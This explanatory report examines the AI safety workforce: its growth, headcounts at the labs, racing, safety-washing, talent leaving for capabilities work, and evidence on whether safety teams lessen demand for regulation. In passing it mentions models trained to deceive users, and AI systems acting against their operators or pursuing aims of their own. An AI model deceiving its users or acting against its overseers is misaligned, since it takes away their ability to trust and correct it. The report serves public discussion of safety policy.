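# Indirect costs of a large AI safety workforce: legitimacy for racing companies and the loss of trained people to capabilities work

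## How large is the AI safety workforce, and why would its growth have hidden costs?

The AI safety workforce consists of the people whom companies, non-profits, universities and governments pay to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Those risks include criminals using AI to break into computer networks, terrorists using it to design weapons, and AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. In 2017 the workforce was small enough to fit in a lecture room. It has since passed a thousand people, and charitable funders are spending heavily to expand it. Whether that growth does good depends partly on the research these people produce and partly on effects largely unrelated to it, some of which may be harmful.

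### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work is meant to make AI less dangerous. For example, a researcher might train a small model to deceive its users in order to practise catching the deception. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. The clearest example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

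An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions and stop inventing facts makes it both less likely to mislead people and easier to sell. The forum post *PSA* calls this "production alignment", where alignment means trying to give an AI system aims that match what people want from it. The post allows that some of this work might help align machines far more capable than humans, but commenters disagreed about how much. One argued that many of the techniques will probably stay important as systems grow more powerful. Another described, without fully endorsing, the view that what works on today's models reveals little about superintelligent ones. People who hold that view may not count the chatbot engineer as part of the safety workforce, though those who agree with the first commenter will.

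The line between safety and capabilities work is just as hard to draw in job advertisements. The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* recounts a complaint to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, about the jobs it recommended at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer on a team working with human data, because it looked more capabilities-focused than the original posting. According to the essay, listings for prompt engineers and IT support remained.

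### How many people there are

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The most detailed public tally, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time make one), with about 600 in technical work and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 did technical work. In three years, the technical workforce doubled and the policy, governance and advocacy workforce grew fivefold.

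The tally's author searched the web, with help from an AI research tool, for organisations that do safety work, then used their websites to estimate how many staff at each one worked on safety. The resulting lists contain 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time equivalents, 620 of them at organisations still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489. A curve fitted to the technical list rises by 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the list uses a single staff figure for every year since an organisation was founded, so a team that grew from five people to forty is counted as forty throughout. The comparison with 2022 may overstate growth, because some of the increase could come from the newer list being more complete.

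People who knew particular organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. The list counted ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there would have said eighteen. It counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre that also covers AI ethics and the humanities, but a member of that centre thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list. Chinese institutes are largely missing, and so are academics who work on safety without using the word. On balance, the true number is probably higher than 1,100, though nobody can say by how much.

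Only a minority of these people do research on alignment itself. According to *PSA*, most of the rest test what models can do, assess risks, work on policy or build demonstrations. One commenter thought the post overstated its case, but still estimated that "probably a few hundred people" work directly on alignment.

As of spring 2026, there was no reliable count of the 2026 workforce. However, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, that around 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and around 300 will complete other kinds. Fellowships last months, and some people take more than one. Even so, this yearly intake is about twice the size of the 2025 workforce, and existing employers could absorb it only by growing very quickly.

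Much of this growth is deliberate. Field-building means growing the safety workforce by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people, and its largest backer is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), written by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work, reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some of it came from field-building organisations, and that respondents knew who was asking. The true share could be much lower, but funders can still make the workforce larger or smaller, so it makes sense to ask whether they should.

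By all of these estimates, the safety workforce is tiny compared with the industry it is meant to restrain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted approximately 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. That figure counts postings rather than people and includes work on AI systems at any kind of employer, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

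### Safety inside the frontier labs

The companies do not publish how many safety staff they have, and they declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson when she asked for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). She turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the full column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is about 3.4% of their staff.

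Glass.ai's count was broad, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders paid bounties for finding faults, and fellows on temporary contracts. It also included work on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health, which many in the safety workforce would regard as a different subject. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the figures were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so 119, its share of the 373, "materially understates" the real number.

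The 2025 tally had given Anthropic 40. Glass.ai's estimate, also made from outside the company but six months later, is three times that. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in whom each one counted. If Glass.ai's figure replaces the tally's for these labs, the worldwide total rises from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

Olson takes the low share as a sign that safety is a lower priority than the labs claim. The 3.4% figure is weak evidence for that, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and, at Google DeepMind, scientists who study proteins. It would be better to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of capabilities researchers, but no lab has released those figures.

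*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, estimates the share of three companies' publications that concern safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke gave only the titles to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each publication concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded these probabilities to a yes or no for safety and fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and, to Finke's surprise, falling steadily at Anthropic.

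That last result is the most doubtful. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies also overlap or nearly do, and a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project. Another commenter raised the more basic problem that labs rarely publish what makes their best models better, while many still publish safety work freely. If so, safety will make up a larger share of these labs' publications than of their effort. Google DeepMind's large body of published natural science has the opposite effect. Finke himself describes the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know. The result is weak evidence about which lab takes safety most seriously.

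### Racing

Frontier labs are odd employers for safety staff because they build the systems that the staff worry about. They also race one another, developing more capable AI at a pace set by their competitors rather than by what anyone knows to be safe.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a lab more focused on safety. The company later adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a public statement of the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. The policy included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product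 Timelines*, Voss (2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure.

Anthropic's decision to pause used to depend on the state of its safeguards, and since the revision it has also depended on how close the nearest rival is. One can defend this change on the grounds that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but that means treating the race as a given.

Labs sometimes pause even while racing. In March 2026, Olson reported former staff as saying they had rarely seen a model held back over safety. But by August, Voss reports, OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) amid concern about the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

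### Indirect value and indirect costs

Some people close to field-building think safety workers matter mainly for their indirect value, meaning the good they do other than through research results. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that very little of safety workers' impact comes from their research. In the commenter's view, most of it comes from helping other people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the danger, and some comes from building tools that help countries or companies coordinate. The commenter gave no figures. Others would add the staffing of government bodies and the influence of conscientious employees inside the labs. The 2025 tally lists about 135 people at the British, European and American AI agencies.

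Safety workers can do good or harm apart from the research they produce. Two such indirect costs have drawn the most concern. The first, the legitimacy cost, arises when safety staff make a racing company more trusted or less regulated. This can happen even if the staff do nothing wrong. A lab that employs well-known safety researchers can point to them when a legislator asks whether it is behaving responsibly.

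The other cost is talent leakage, the movement of people recruited or trained for safety into capabilities work. Safety programmes teach skills that frontier labs want. 80,000 Hours notes that AI firms can offer millions of dollars to people who speed up progress, which safety organisations cannot match. It also notes that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff. Some data exist on how many trainees make this move.

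Advocates of field-building acknowledge that it can backfire. 80,000 Hours lists steering someone into work with a negative impact among the risks, and Bergal lists empowering people who end up making things worse. Both believe that the good outweighs the harm, and 80,000 Hours reasons that bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. Both also have a stake in the answer, since 80,000 Hours does field-building and Bergal funds it. Bad outcomes can be rare and still matter, though, if one person who leaves for a frontier lab can undo the work of several who stay in safety.

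### The average member and the marginal entrant

A funder deciding whether to enlarge the workforce needs to know the effect of the marginal entrant, the next person to join, which can differ greatly from that of the average member. In an invented example, a workforce of 1,000 people does 10 units of good per person, or 10,000 in all. A funder then trains 100 more. The most valuable jobs are already filled, so the 90 trainees who stay in safety do 3 units of good each, which adds 270. The other ten go into capabilities work and do 20 units of harm each, which subtracts 200. Frontier labs now have more safety staff to show to regulators, and the lighter scrutiny that follows does another 100 units of harm, so training the 100 people results in a net loss of 30 units.

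The expansion has made things worse by 30 units. But the average across all 1,100 people is still about 9 units of good each, so anyone who judged the workforce by its average would call for further expansion. If each leaver did half as much harm, the expansion would instead have a net benefit of 70 units.

The marginal entrant may well do less good than the average member. 80,000 Hours describes talent as "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people are far more productive than the rest, and those few raise the average. AI may also be making newcomers less useful. A commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the coming year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. However, employers report that they struggle to fill some posts, particularly senior ones and those in operations, and a person who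 can run an organisation might be worth more than the average member. But the fellowships of 2026 are training roughly seven researchers for every person trained in anything else, so the typical entrant is a researcher rather than someone who can run an organisation.

The two costs need not grow in proportion to the workforce either. A lab with 119 safety staff can already present itself as responsible, and hiring one more adds little to that impression. Much of the legitimacy cost may therefore already exist, and would remain if field-building stopped. Leakage can keep growing, because every new class of trainees adds people who might leave.

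## How could safety staff make a racing company look more responsible than it is?

Safety staff give a frontier lab undue legitimacy when people outside the company notice them, conclude that the lab is more careful than it is, and do less to restrain it. If the lab is as careful as they think, this harm does not arise, because a careful company deserves some trust. The harm also arises only if outsiders would have acted had they known how safe the lab was.

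### Where the word "safety-washing" comes from

Companies greenwash when they present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" for the AI equivalent, in a post of that name on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. His main example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly reserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the reserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl confirmed that both exist but was less sure of the figures.

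He also discusses the cards that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that the cards do a little good on balance, and that some hoteliers mean what the cards say. Greenwashing can therefore do some good and involve sincere people. A safety team could likewise do useful research and still make its employer look more responsible than it is.

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl also predicts that as alignment attracts more money and people, more of those people will gain from passing off their projects as alignment work. His example was a new company that planned to train AI to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he knew of it only from the company's website.

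One commenter remembered often hearing the word "safetywashing" among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018, and another forum writer came up with it independently in January 2023. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought it into the research literature with *Safetywashing*, a paper on whether the standard tests of AI safety measure safety at all. They describe AI safety as a poorly defined and inconsistently measured field. Without an agreed measure of safety, outsiders must judge a company by what they can easily see, such as its safety team.

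Some people use "safety-washing" only where somebody means to mislead. The legitimacy cost is broader, since it can arise without any such intent.

### Five audiences

Most people will never meet a safety researcher, but they may see an interview, a news story about using AI to align AI, or a colourful picture of what goes on inside a model. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* gives the last two as examples of safety-washing. Viewers may infer that experts have the problem under control, and those who believe that have little reason to support a campaign for stricter rules.

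Lawmakers see more of the labs than the public does. A lab can send them a well-informed researcher, give them a published safety policy and name the outside organisations that test its models. A legislator with no technical staff might infer that the lab understands the danger better than any regulator could, and that its voluntary precautions already cover most of it. The legislator might then drop a binding rule, or write one that requires only what the labs already do. Ellen raised a similar concern when he complained to 80,000 Hours about its job listings. He asked how it weighed the benefits of alignment work against the chance that labs would use that work to avoid stricter mandates, such as a duty to document the copyrighted material in their training data.

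Labs compete for engineers, and safety staff can make a lab more attractive to them. An engineer who is uneasy about capabilities work may see that people she admires work on safety at the same company. She may also find the company on a job board for people who want to do good. She may then infer that a decent person could work there and take the capabilities job. A reader asked 80,000 Hours whether its recommendations gave labs this kind of "halo effect". The people who run its job board say that listing a job does not endorse the employer, but a job-seeker who clicks straight through to the application may never learn that.

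Good behaviour in today's chatbot reveals little about the dangers of a much more capable successor. But a customer who finds the chatbot polite and seldom wrong, and knows the company's reputation for care, may infer that the company's whole programme is safe and never ask what it is building next.

The safety community, meaning the workforce and the funders and volunteers around it, should be the hardest audience to fool, but it also has the most friends inside the labs. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), Ellen writes that the community broadly supported Anthropic from the start, with prominent members urging engineers to apply and wealthy allies investing. The company then moved from cautious research towards selling models to Amazon and the military, Ellen writes, while people on LessWrong kept supporting its safety work and raised their doubts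 in side conversations. On this account, the community sees trusted colleagues at the company, infers that the company shares its aims, and so does not criticise it publicly or send its best people elsewhere.

### Ellen's argument that lab safety research does harm

Appearances are one of several reasons Ellen gives against safety research at labs. He also thinks that alignment techniques make products easier to sell, and that competition leads managers to move researchers onto work they never signed up for. He set out the argument about appearances most fully in an exchange with a critic. There he separated actual safety, which depends on what AI does to people and the world, from perceived safety, which is how safe people believe it to be. His argument has five premises:

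- Labs depend on the rest of society. Investors, customers, staff and regulators could each force a lab to slow down.
- These outsiders act on perceived safety. They form their view partly from using the products, and mostly from what they hear and read.
- Safety research at a lab, and the publicity around it, raises perceived safety.
- The same research does almost nothing for actual safety, because making general-purpose AI safe is intractable at the size and speed at which labs now build it. The inputs vary too much, and the outputs reach too many settings, for anyone to contain what could go wrong. Makers of aircraft and medical devices avoid this problem by designing each machine for a narrow use.
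- Restricting the labs would improve actual safety, but people support restrictions less when they perceive the labs as safe.

Ellen concludes that safety researchers at labs mostly raise perceived safety, and so close off the restrictions that would have made people safer.

Intractability cannot deliver that conclusion alone. If safety research achieves nothing, its value is zero, and Ellen agreed with his critic that this premise can push the value no lower. The harm has to come from lost restrictions. One can write the argument as a sum:

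net effect = gain in actual safety − (rise in perceived safety × restriction lost per unit of that rise × value of the restriction)

If the gain is zero, any loss of restriction makes the total negative, so Ellen doesn't need to measure anything. If the gain is above zero, whether the total is negative depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which nobody has measured. The value of restriction may also change. If research can make powerful AI safe, restriction is no longer the only route to safety, though it could still help by giving the research time to work.

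Without the intractability premise, the argument no longer shows that lab safety research is harmful in general, or that labs should do less of it. It still supports two more modest conclusions. Labs benefit from looking safe whether or not they are, so they have a reason to favour safety projects that look good over those that would help more. Any estimate of the good done by lab safety staff should also subtract something for the harm of making their lab look more responsible than it is.

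The premise is a very strong claim. Ellen's critic thought that imperfect methods might keep AI under control long enough for it to help with the harder safety problems. Ellen replied that people who hope for this have not investigated the fundamental limits of control. Neither has a proof, but Ellen's claim is more ambitious because it rules out a whole class of solutions that nobody has finished trying.

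The critic also doubted that good safety work always makes a lab look safer, since a team that monitors a model for dangerous abilities might find some and alarm regulators. Ellen answered that monitoring is good marketing too, because it suggests that the company's AI is powerful enough to need watching. The critic also questioned whether investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a lab with worse researchers would look about as responsible. Ellen called this a fair argument.

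### Replies from people who favour working with the labs

80,000 Hours publicly disagreed with Ellen. Its reply, signed by a staff member named Benjamin, said lab work might be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety roles. 80,000 Hours makes the longer case in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), which sums up its advice as "it's complicated". Some jobs at labs target the largest sources of danger, so a person can reduce risk in one of them even if the company as a whole increases it. Lab staff also have better models and more computing power than outsiders do.

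A responsible lab might also set an example. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. These benefits are a good answer to the claim that safety staff don't make AI any safer, but they don't settle how much the staff make a company look more responsible than it is. Three companies with written policies may take more care, but they may also persuade legislators that the industry can regulate itself.

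Another reply, from a commenter on Ellen's essay, is that if a committed person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The safety-washing would then continue almost as effectively, and the lab would have lost a conscientious employee. This is reasonable advice for one person, but Ellen answered that he was thinking about what a whole community does. He said that if 80,000 Hours and similar bodies stopped recommending the labs, many people would notice that something was wrong, and that he would prefer the labs to hire less talented people who look less trustworthy.

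80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. It points out that the person a company chooses is probably better than the next candidate, and that a larger supply of talent lets the company do more work. The argument is even weaker as a reason to train hundreds more people, because training changes who the next candidate is.

The same commenter thought that concerned staff gradually change what a company believes. People who work together come to share opinions, so a lab where some employees argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take that danger more seriously than a lab where nobody does. But *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote shortly before joining a lab's safety team, warns newcomers that they should expect their own views to drift towards those of the people around them, and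 that changing a whole company is much harder than changing one's team. If safety staff are anything like the 3.4% of employees that Glass.ai found, most of the influence will come from their colleagues outside safety. A small group can still matter if executives listen to it, but that depends more on the executives than on the group's size.

Critics find it odd that the safety community cooperates with AI labs, and a comparison with the oil industry shows why. If Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community", with Exxon handling capabilities and Greenpeace handling safety, and their staff went to the same parties, environmentalists would think it absurd, but much of AI safety has worked this way.

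Defenders of the arrangement say that open hostility would do the most damage to the companies most capable of shame, and that if those companies slowed down, less careful ones would take the lead. In one hypothetical, a careful lab builds superintelligence in 2040 or a careless one builds it in 2044. Four extra years of research might not make up for the lab being careless, though thirty might. Labs also pay for safety teams and let them use the newest models. And the safety field recruits AI researchers, who generally like AI research. Hostility could lead them to see safety people the way oil workers see environmentalists.

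Richard Ngo, who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI at the time, described a hopeful version of this cooperation. The safety community would come to know the most about the best AI systems, and the brightest young researchers would join it for its discussions. Elsewhere, Ngo accepts that climate activists have succeeded in steering money into renewable energy, but he thinks alignment research is harder to speed up because progress is harder to measure and money is less of a bottleneck.

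These are sensible reasons to cooperate, but a field that needs the labs' models, salaries and goodwill also has reason to keep quiet about their faults, which is how the safety community comes to be fooled. The defence also assumes that the leading labs are more careful than those behind them. The more competition sets the pace for every lab, the smaller that difference is and the weaker the case for protecting the leaders.

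### Does a larger workforce provide more cover?

Suppose a company needs only a visible safety team to look responsible. In an invented example, each safety employee does 1 unit of good. The first ten make the company look responsible enough to do 90 units of harm. The next ninety together allow 10 more units of harm, and the hundred after that allow 1 more.

| Safety staff | Good done | Harm from cover | Net effect |
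|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | −80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 101 | +99 |

A team of ten is harmful overall here, but every hire after the tenth does more good than harm. The hundredth adds 1 unit of good and about a ninth of a unit of harm. Someone who regrets that the company ever had a safety team should still want it to hire more people. This result depends on each new hire doing some good. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that opposes joining frontier labs, disputes this, arguing that one more researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds much.

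Now suppose that cover comes from the wider field. The workforce doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, and the newcomers do 1 unit of good each, for a total of 1,000. Ten of them become well known, and each provides cover for 60 units of harm by joining labs or speaking well of them. Others staff four new organisations that test AI models for the labs, and each organisation provides cover for 75 units. The added harm is 900 units, so the expansion does 100 units of net good. But a modest change in one of these guesses can reverse the result. If each well-known person provides cover for 80 units instead of 60, the added harm rises to 1,100 and the expansion does 100 units of net harm.

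For headcount alone, the first example is probably closer to the truth. Olson's difficulty in getting figures from the labs is weak evidence for this, because a company that expected a bigger team to win it more trust would want to publish the number unless it was embarrassing. Ellen's critic was probably also right that few outsiders can judge a team's quality.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he was leaving the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He worried that safety-focused people who join AI companies may seem to endorse them more than they do, leading others to trust the companies too much. He also saw a risk that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could make people less willing to speak out against it. Well-known people like Carlsmith are scarce,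 and doubling the number of trainees will probably not double their number. However, if most of them end up at one company, its appearance of responsibility could grow faster than the field.

Outside evaluators, who test models they did not build, are the most disputed case. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that these evaluators help the companies with public relations. It names Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the leading examples. The labs decide whether and when these organisations get access to a model, and on what confidentiality terms. Insiders told the adviser that they could lose access if they spoke against the labs. He also thinks that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about human extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. In his view, testing also shifts the burden of proof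 to the public, who must show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

Commenters objected that evaluators had often helped get AI laws passed, citing the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. One added that legislators find it easier to require testing once organisations exist that can do it. If they are right, some evaluators lead to more regulation of the labs, and the 75 units in the example above should be smaller or even count as a benefit. An evaluator's effect depends largely on whether it can publish unfavourable findings and whether a law requires anyone to act on them.

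A growing safety field also gives labs more recruits. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, many more people already want to join lab safety teams than the labs can hire. More applicants would not make those teams larger, but they would make it easier for a lab to replace people who resign in protest, and so to keep looking responsible. One commenter on the post noted that doing the same kind of safety research outside the labs has many of the same drawbacks, including safety-washing. Working outside the labs helps only if researchers use their independence, for instance by arguing publicly that a lab released a model too early. A newcomer who takes a job doing this could make it harder for labs to look more responsible than they are.

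### How safety staff can lend less cover

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he tried to limit the endorsement this implied by writing down where he disagreed with the company. He wrote that he was substantially more worried than the typical person there about AI systems that pursue aims of their own, that he would plausibly push harder for regulation, and that he did not endorse everything Anthropic had done. He admitted that the move still carried some approval, since he felt better about joining Anthropic than he would about joining some of its rivals.

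Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its permission only for public writing about his work there. He may write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he finds that he can't write what he wants, he will count that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could quit, or see his Anthropic shares lose value, without hardship. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his essay discussed whether people in his position should refuse shares altogether. Refusing them would make his praise of the company easier to believe, but keeping them may make his warnings more convincing, because he would stand to lose money by giving them.

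Researchers can also say what their work does not show. AISI states that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments" of safety and that it does not aim to call any system safe. The head of METR said in an interview that she would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to raise the alarm. Such statements are most useful beside the results, because a company quoting the results would then have to cut them out.

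A commenter on Scholl's post recommended a questionnaire in which researchers who claim that a paper reduces extreme risks from AI must explain how. This might expose weak claims, but other researchers fear that it would encourage them. Almost any AI paper could help with safety in some unlikely case, and researchers who are asked for such a case will usually give one. Answers about how the paper might make AI more dangerous would be harder to use as publicity.

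Career advisers could make a similar change. Ellen suggested that 80,000 Hours link to its own advice on reducing the harms of lab work directly above the button for each lab's job advertisement, so that readers would see the warning before they applied. Carlsmith's reservations may be easier to miss, because a legislator who hears that he has joined Anthropic is unlikely to read a long essay about why.

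## Is there evidence that safety work buys companies trust or lighter rules?

No published study appears to have measured whether safety staff make people trust an AI company more or want it regulated less. Such a study would be cheap. A researcher could describe the same lab to two groups of people, mention its safety team to only one, and ask both how strictly the government should treat the lab. For now, the evidence comes from surveys about AI companies in general, experiments in other industries, and what happened to labs that lost safety teams or let their models cause trouble.

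Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, describes interviews with 25 tech employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, about what gets in the way of that work. The interviews concern what responsible AI teams can achieve within a company, so they offer little evidence of how outsiders view those teams.

A survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is more relevant. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a tech company and coming to believe that its largest model had experiences of its own. Different groups read versions with or without safeguards, then rated their support for the project. In the control group, about 42% of the public supported it and 34% opposed it. Researchers could adapt this design to study safety teams, but the possibility that an AI system has experiences raises different concerns from companies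 racing to build AI.

### What the polls show

Most Americans distrust AI companies, though safety teams may have improved the companies' image. In August 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. A 2025 Pew survey cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the AI experts in the survey, who presumably know more than most people about what safety teams do, 55% also had little or no confidence.

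People also doubt the industry's motives. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the rules AI companies propose for their own industry mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protect the public. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute is a think tank with a view on AI policy, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Verasight, a polling firm, found 89% support for independent review before release.

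These polls can't rule out that safety teams give AI companies legitimacy, since trust might be even lower without the teams, but they suggest that any such effect on the general public is limited. Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, the government or Anthropic. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% did not know enough about the situation to say. Anthropic probably has the strongest reputation for safety of any frontier lab, yet only about a third of the people who had an opinion chose it.

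Even if safety staff raise trust, more trust may not reduce demand for rules, and surveys disagree on whether it does. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covering seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. It found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it.

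The results may differ because the American survey asked about slowing AI down and banning some advanced systems, while the seven-country survey asked whether AI requires regulation at all. Someone who trusts the labs could accept regulation in principle and still oppose a ban. Neither result establishes cause and effect, because people who like AI may both trust the companies that make it and dislike restrictions on it.

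### Experiments on voluntary action in other industries

The best evidence that voluntary action can weaken demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) suspected that firms could use modest private regulation, meaning voluntary efforts to restrain their own behaviour, to head off stricter laws. They tested this with experiments on how voters, activists and government officials each responded to voluntary environmental programmes.

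Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The result for activists is the most surprising, because people who campaign on an issue would seem the hardest to satisfy. The researchers recruited the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. If the finding carries over to AI, the safety community could be open to the same kind of persuasion as legislators.

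In an article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explained that firms may do more than the law requires to signal that they are dealing with a problem themselves and that costly regulation is unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019). A firm only has to do enough to make a new law seem less worth the trouble, even if it doesn't solve the problem.

Another pair of studies found that voluntary action can have the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler looked at contested practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They considered whether the public would take a company's change in practice as a sign that a law was unnecessary or that one was needed. They found that corporate announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

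The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone adopt the practice a company had just adopted, while Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws much tougher than the voluntary programme. Voluntary action may increase support for writing the industry's current practice into law and reduce support for going beyond it.

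California's history fits that pattern. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires frontier labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The leading labs had already published such plans voluntarily. But ordinary lobbying, or a governor's fear of driving a rich industry out of his state, would have produced the same result.

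### How far the experiments apply to AI

The closest match in AI is the voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023. Like the environmental programmes, these were joint promises of self-restraint by much of an industry. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they included a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". Safety staff were therefore part of what the companies offered when no federal law required anything similar.

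If the companies hoped to hold off binding rules, they didn't succeed for long. Three months after the first commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was fairly mild, and it might have been stricter without the commitments. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 for reasons that had little to do with the companies' safety work.

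Safety staff also differ from an environmental programme in ways that probably weaken the effect. A programme commits a firm to do something, such as cutting pollution, whereas a firm can ignore its safety team's advice. People in an experiment have just read about the programme, but most voters will never read about a lab's safety team. Legislators and activists are more likely to have read about it, and their response matters most to whether safety work gives racing companies legitimacy.

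The effect may also depend on how much people already trusted the industry. Many people suspect AI companies of writing rules to suit themselves, so they may discount voluntary promises. Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when the whole industry took part, but AI labs differ widely in how many safety staff they employ. The finding suggests that a good safety team at one lab does less to prevent regulation than a modest standard that all labs adopt.

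The effect might be stronger in AI in one respect, because officials depend heavily on the labs to explain what a new model can do, whereas they can measure pollution in a river without the polluter's help. Nobody has tested whether this dependence outweighs the differences above. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such cover can exist, but they are little help in estimating how much of it AI safety staff provide.

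### When OpenAI dissolved its safety teams

If having a safety team earns a company trust, dissolving the team should reduce that trust. OpenAI has dissolved safety teams at least twice. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. TechTarget quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, and its other research groups took over the team's work. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

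In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked among other things whether the company would keep its promise about computing power, but no federal law followed. The letter is some evidence that the team had been shielding OpenAI from scrutiny, since its loss led legislators to ask questions. However, the press had also reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and the senators asked about that too.

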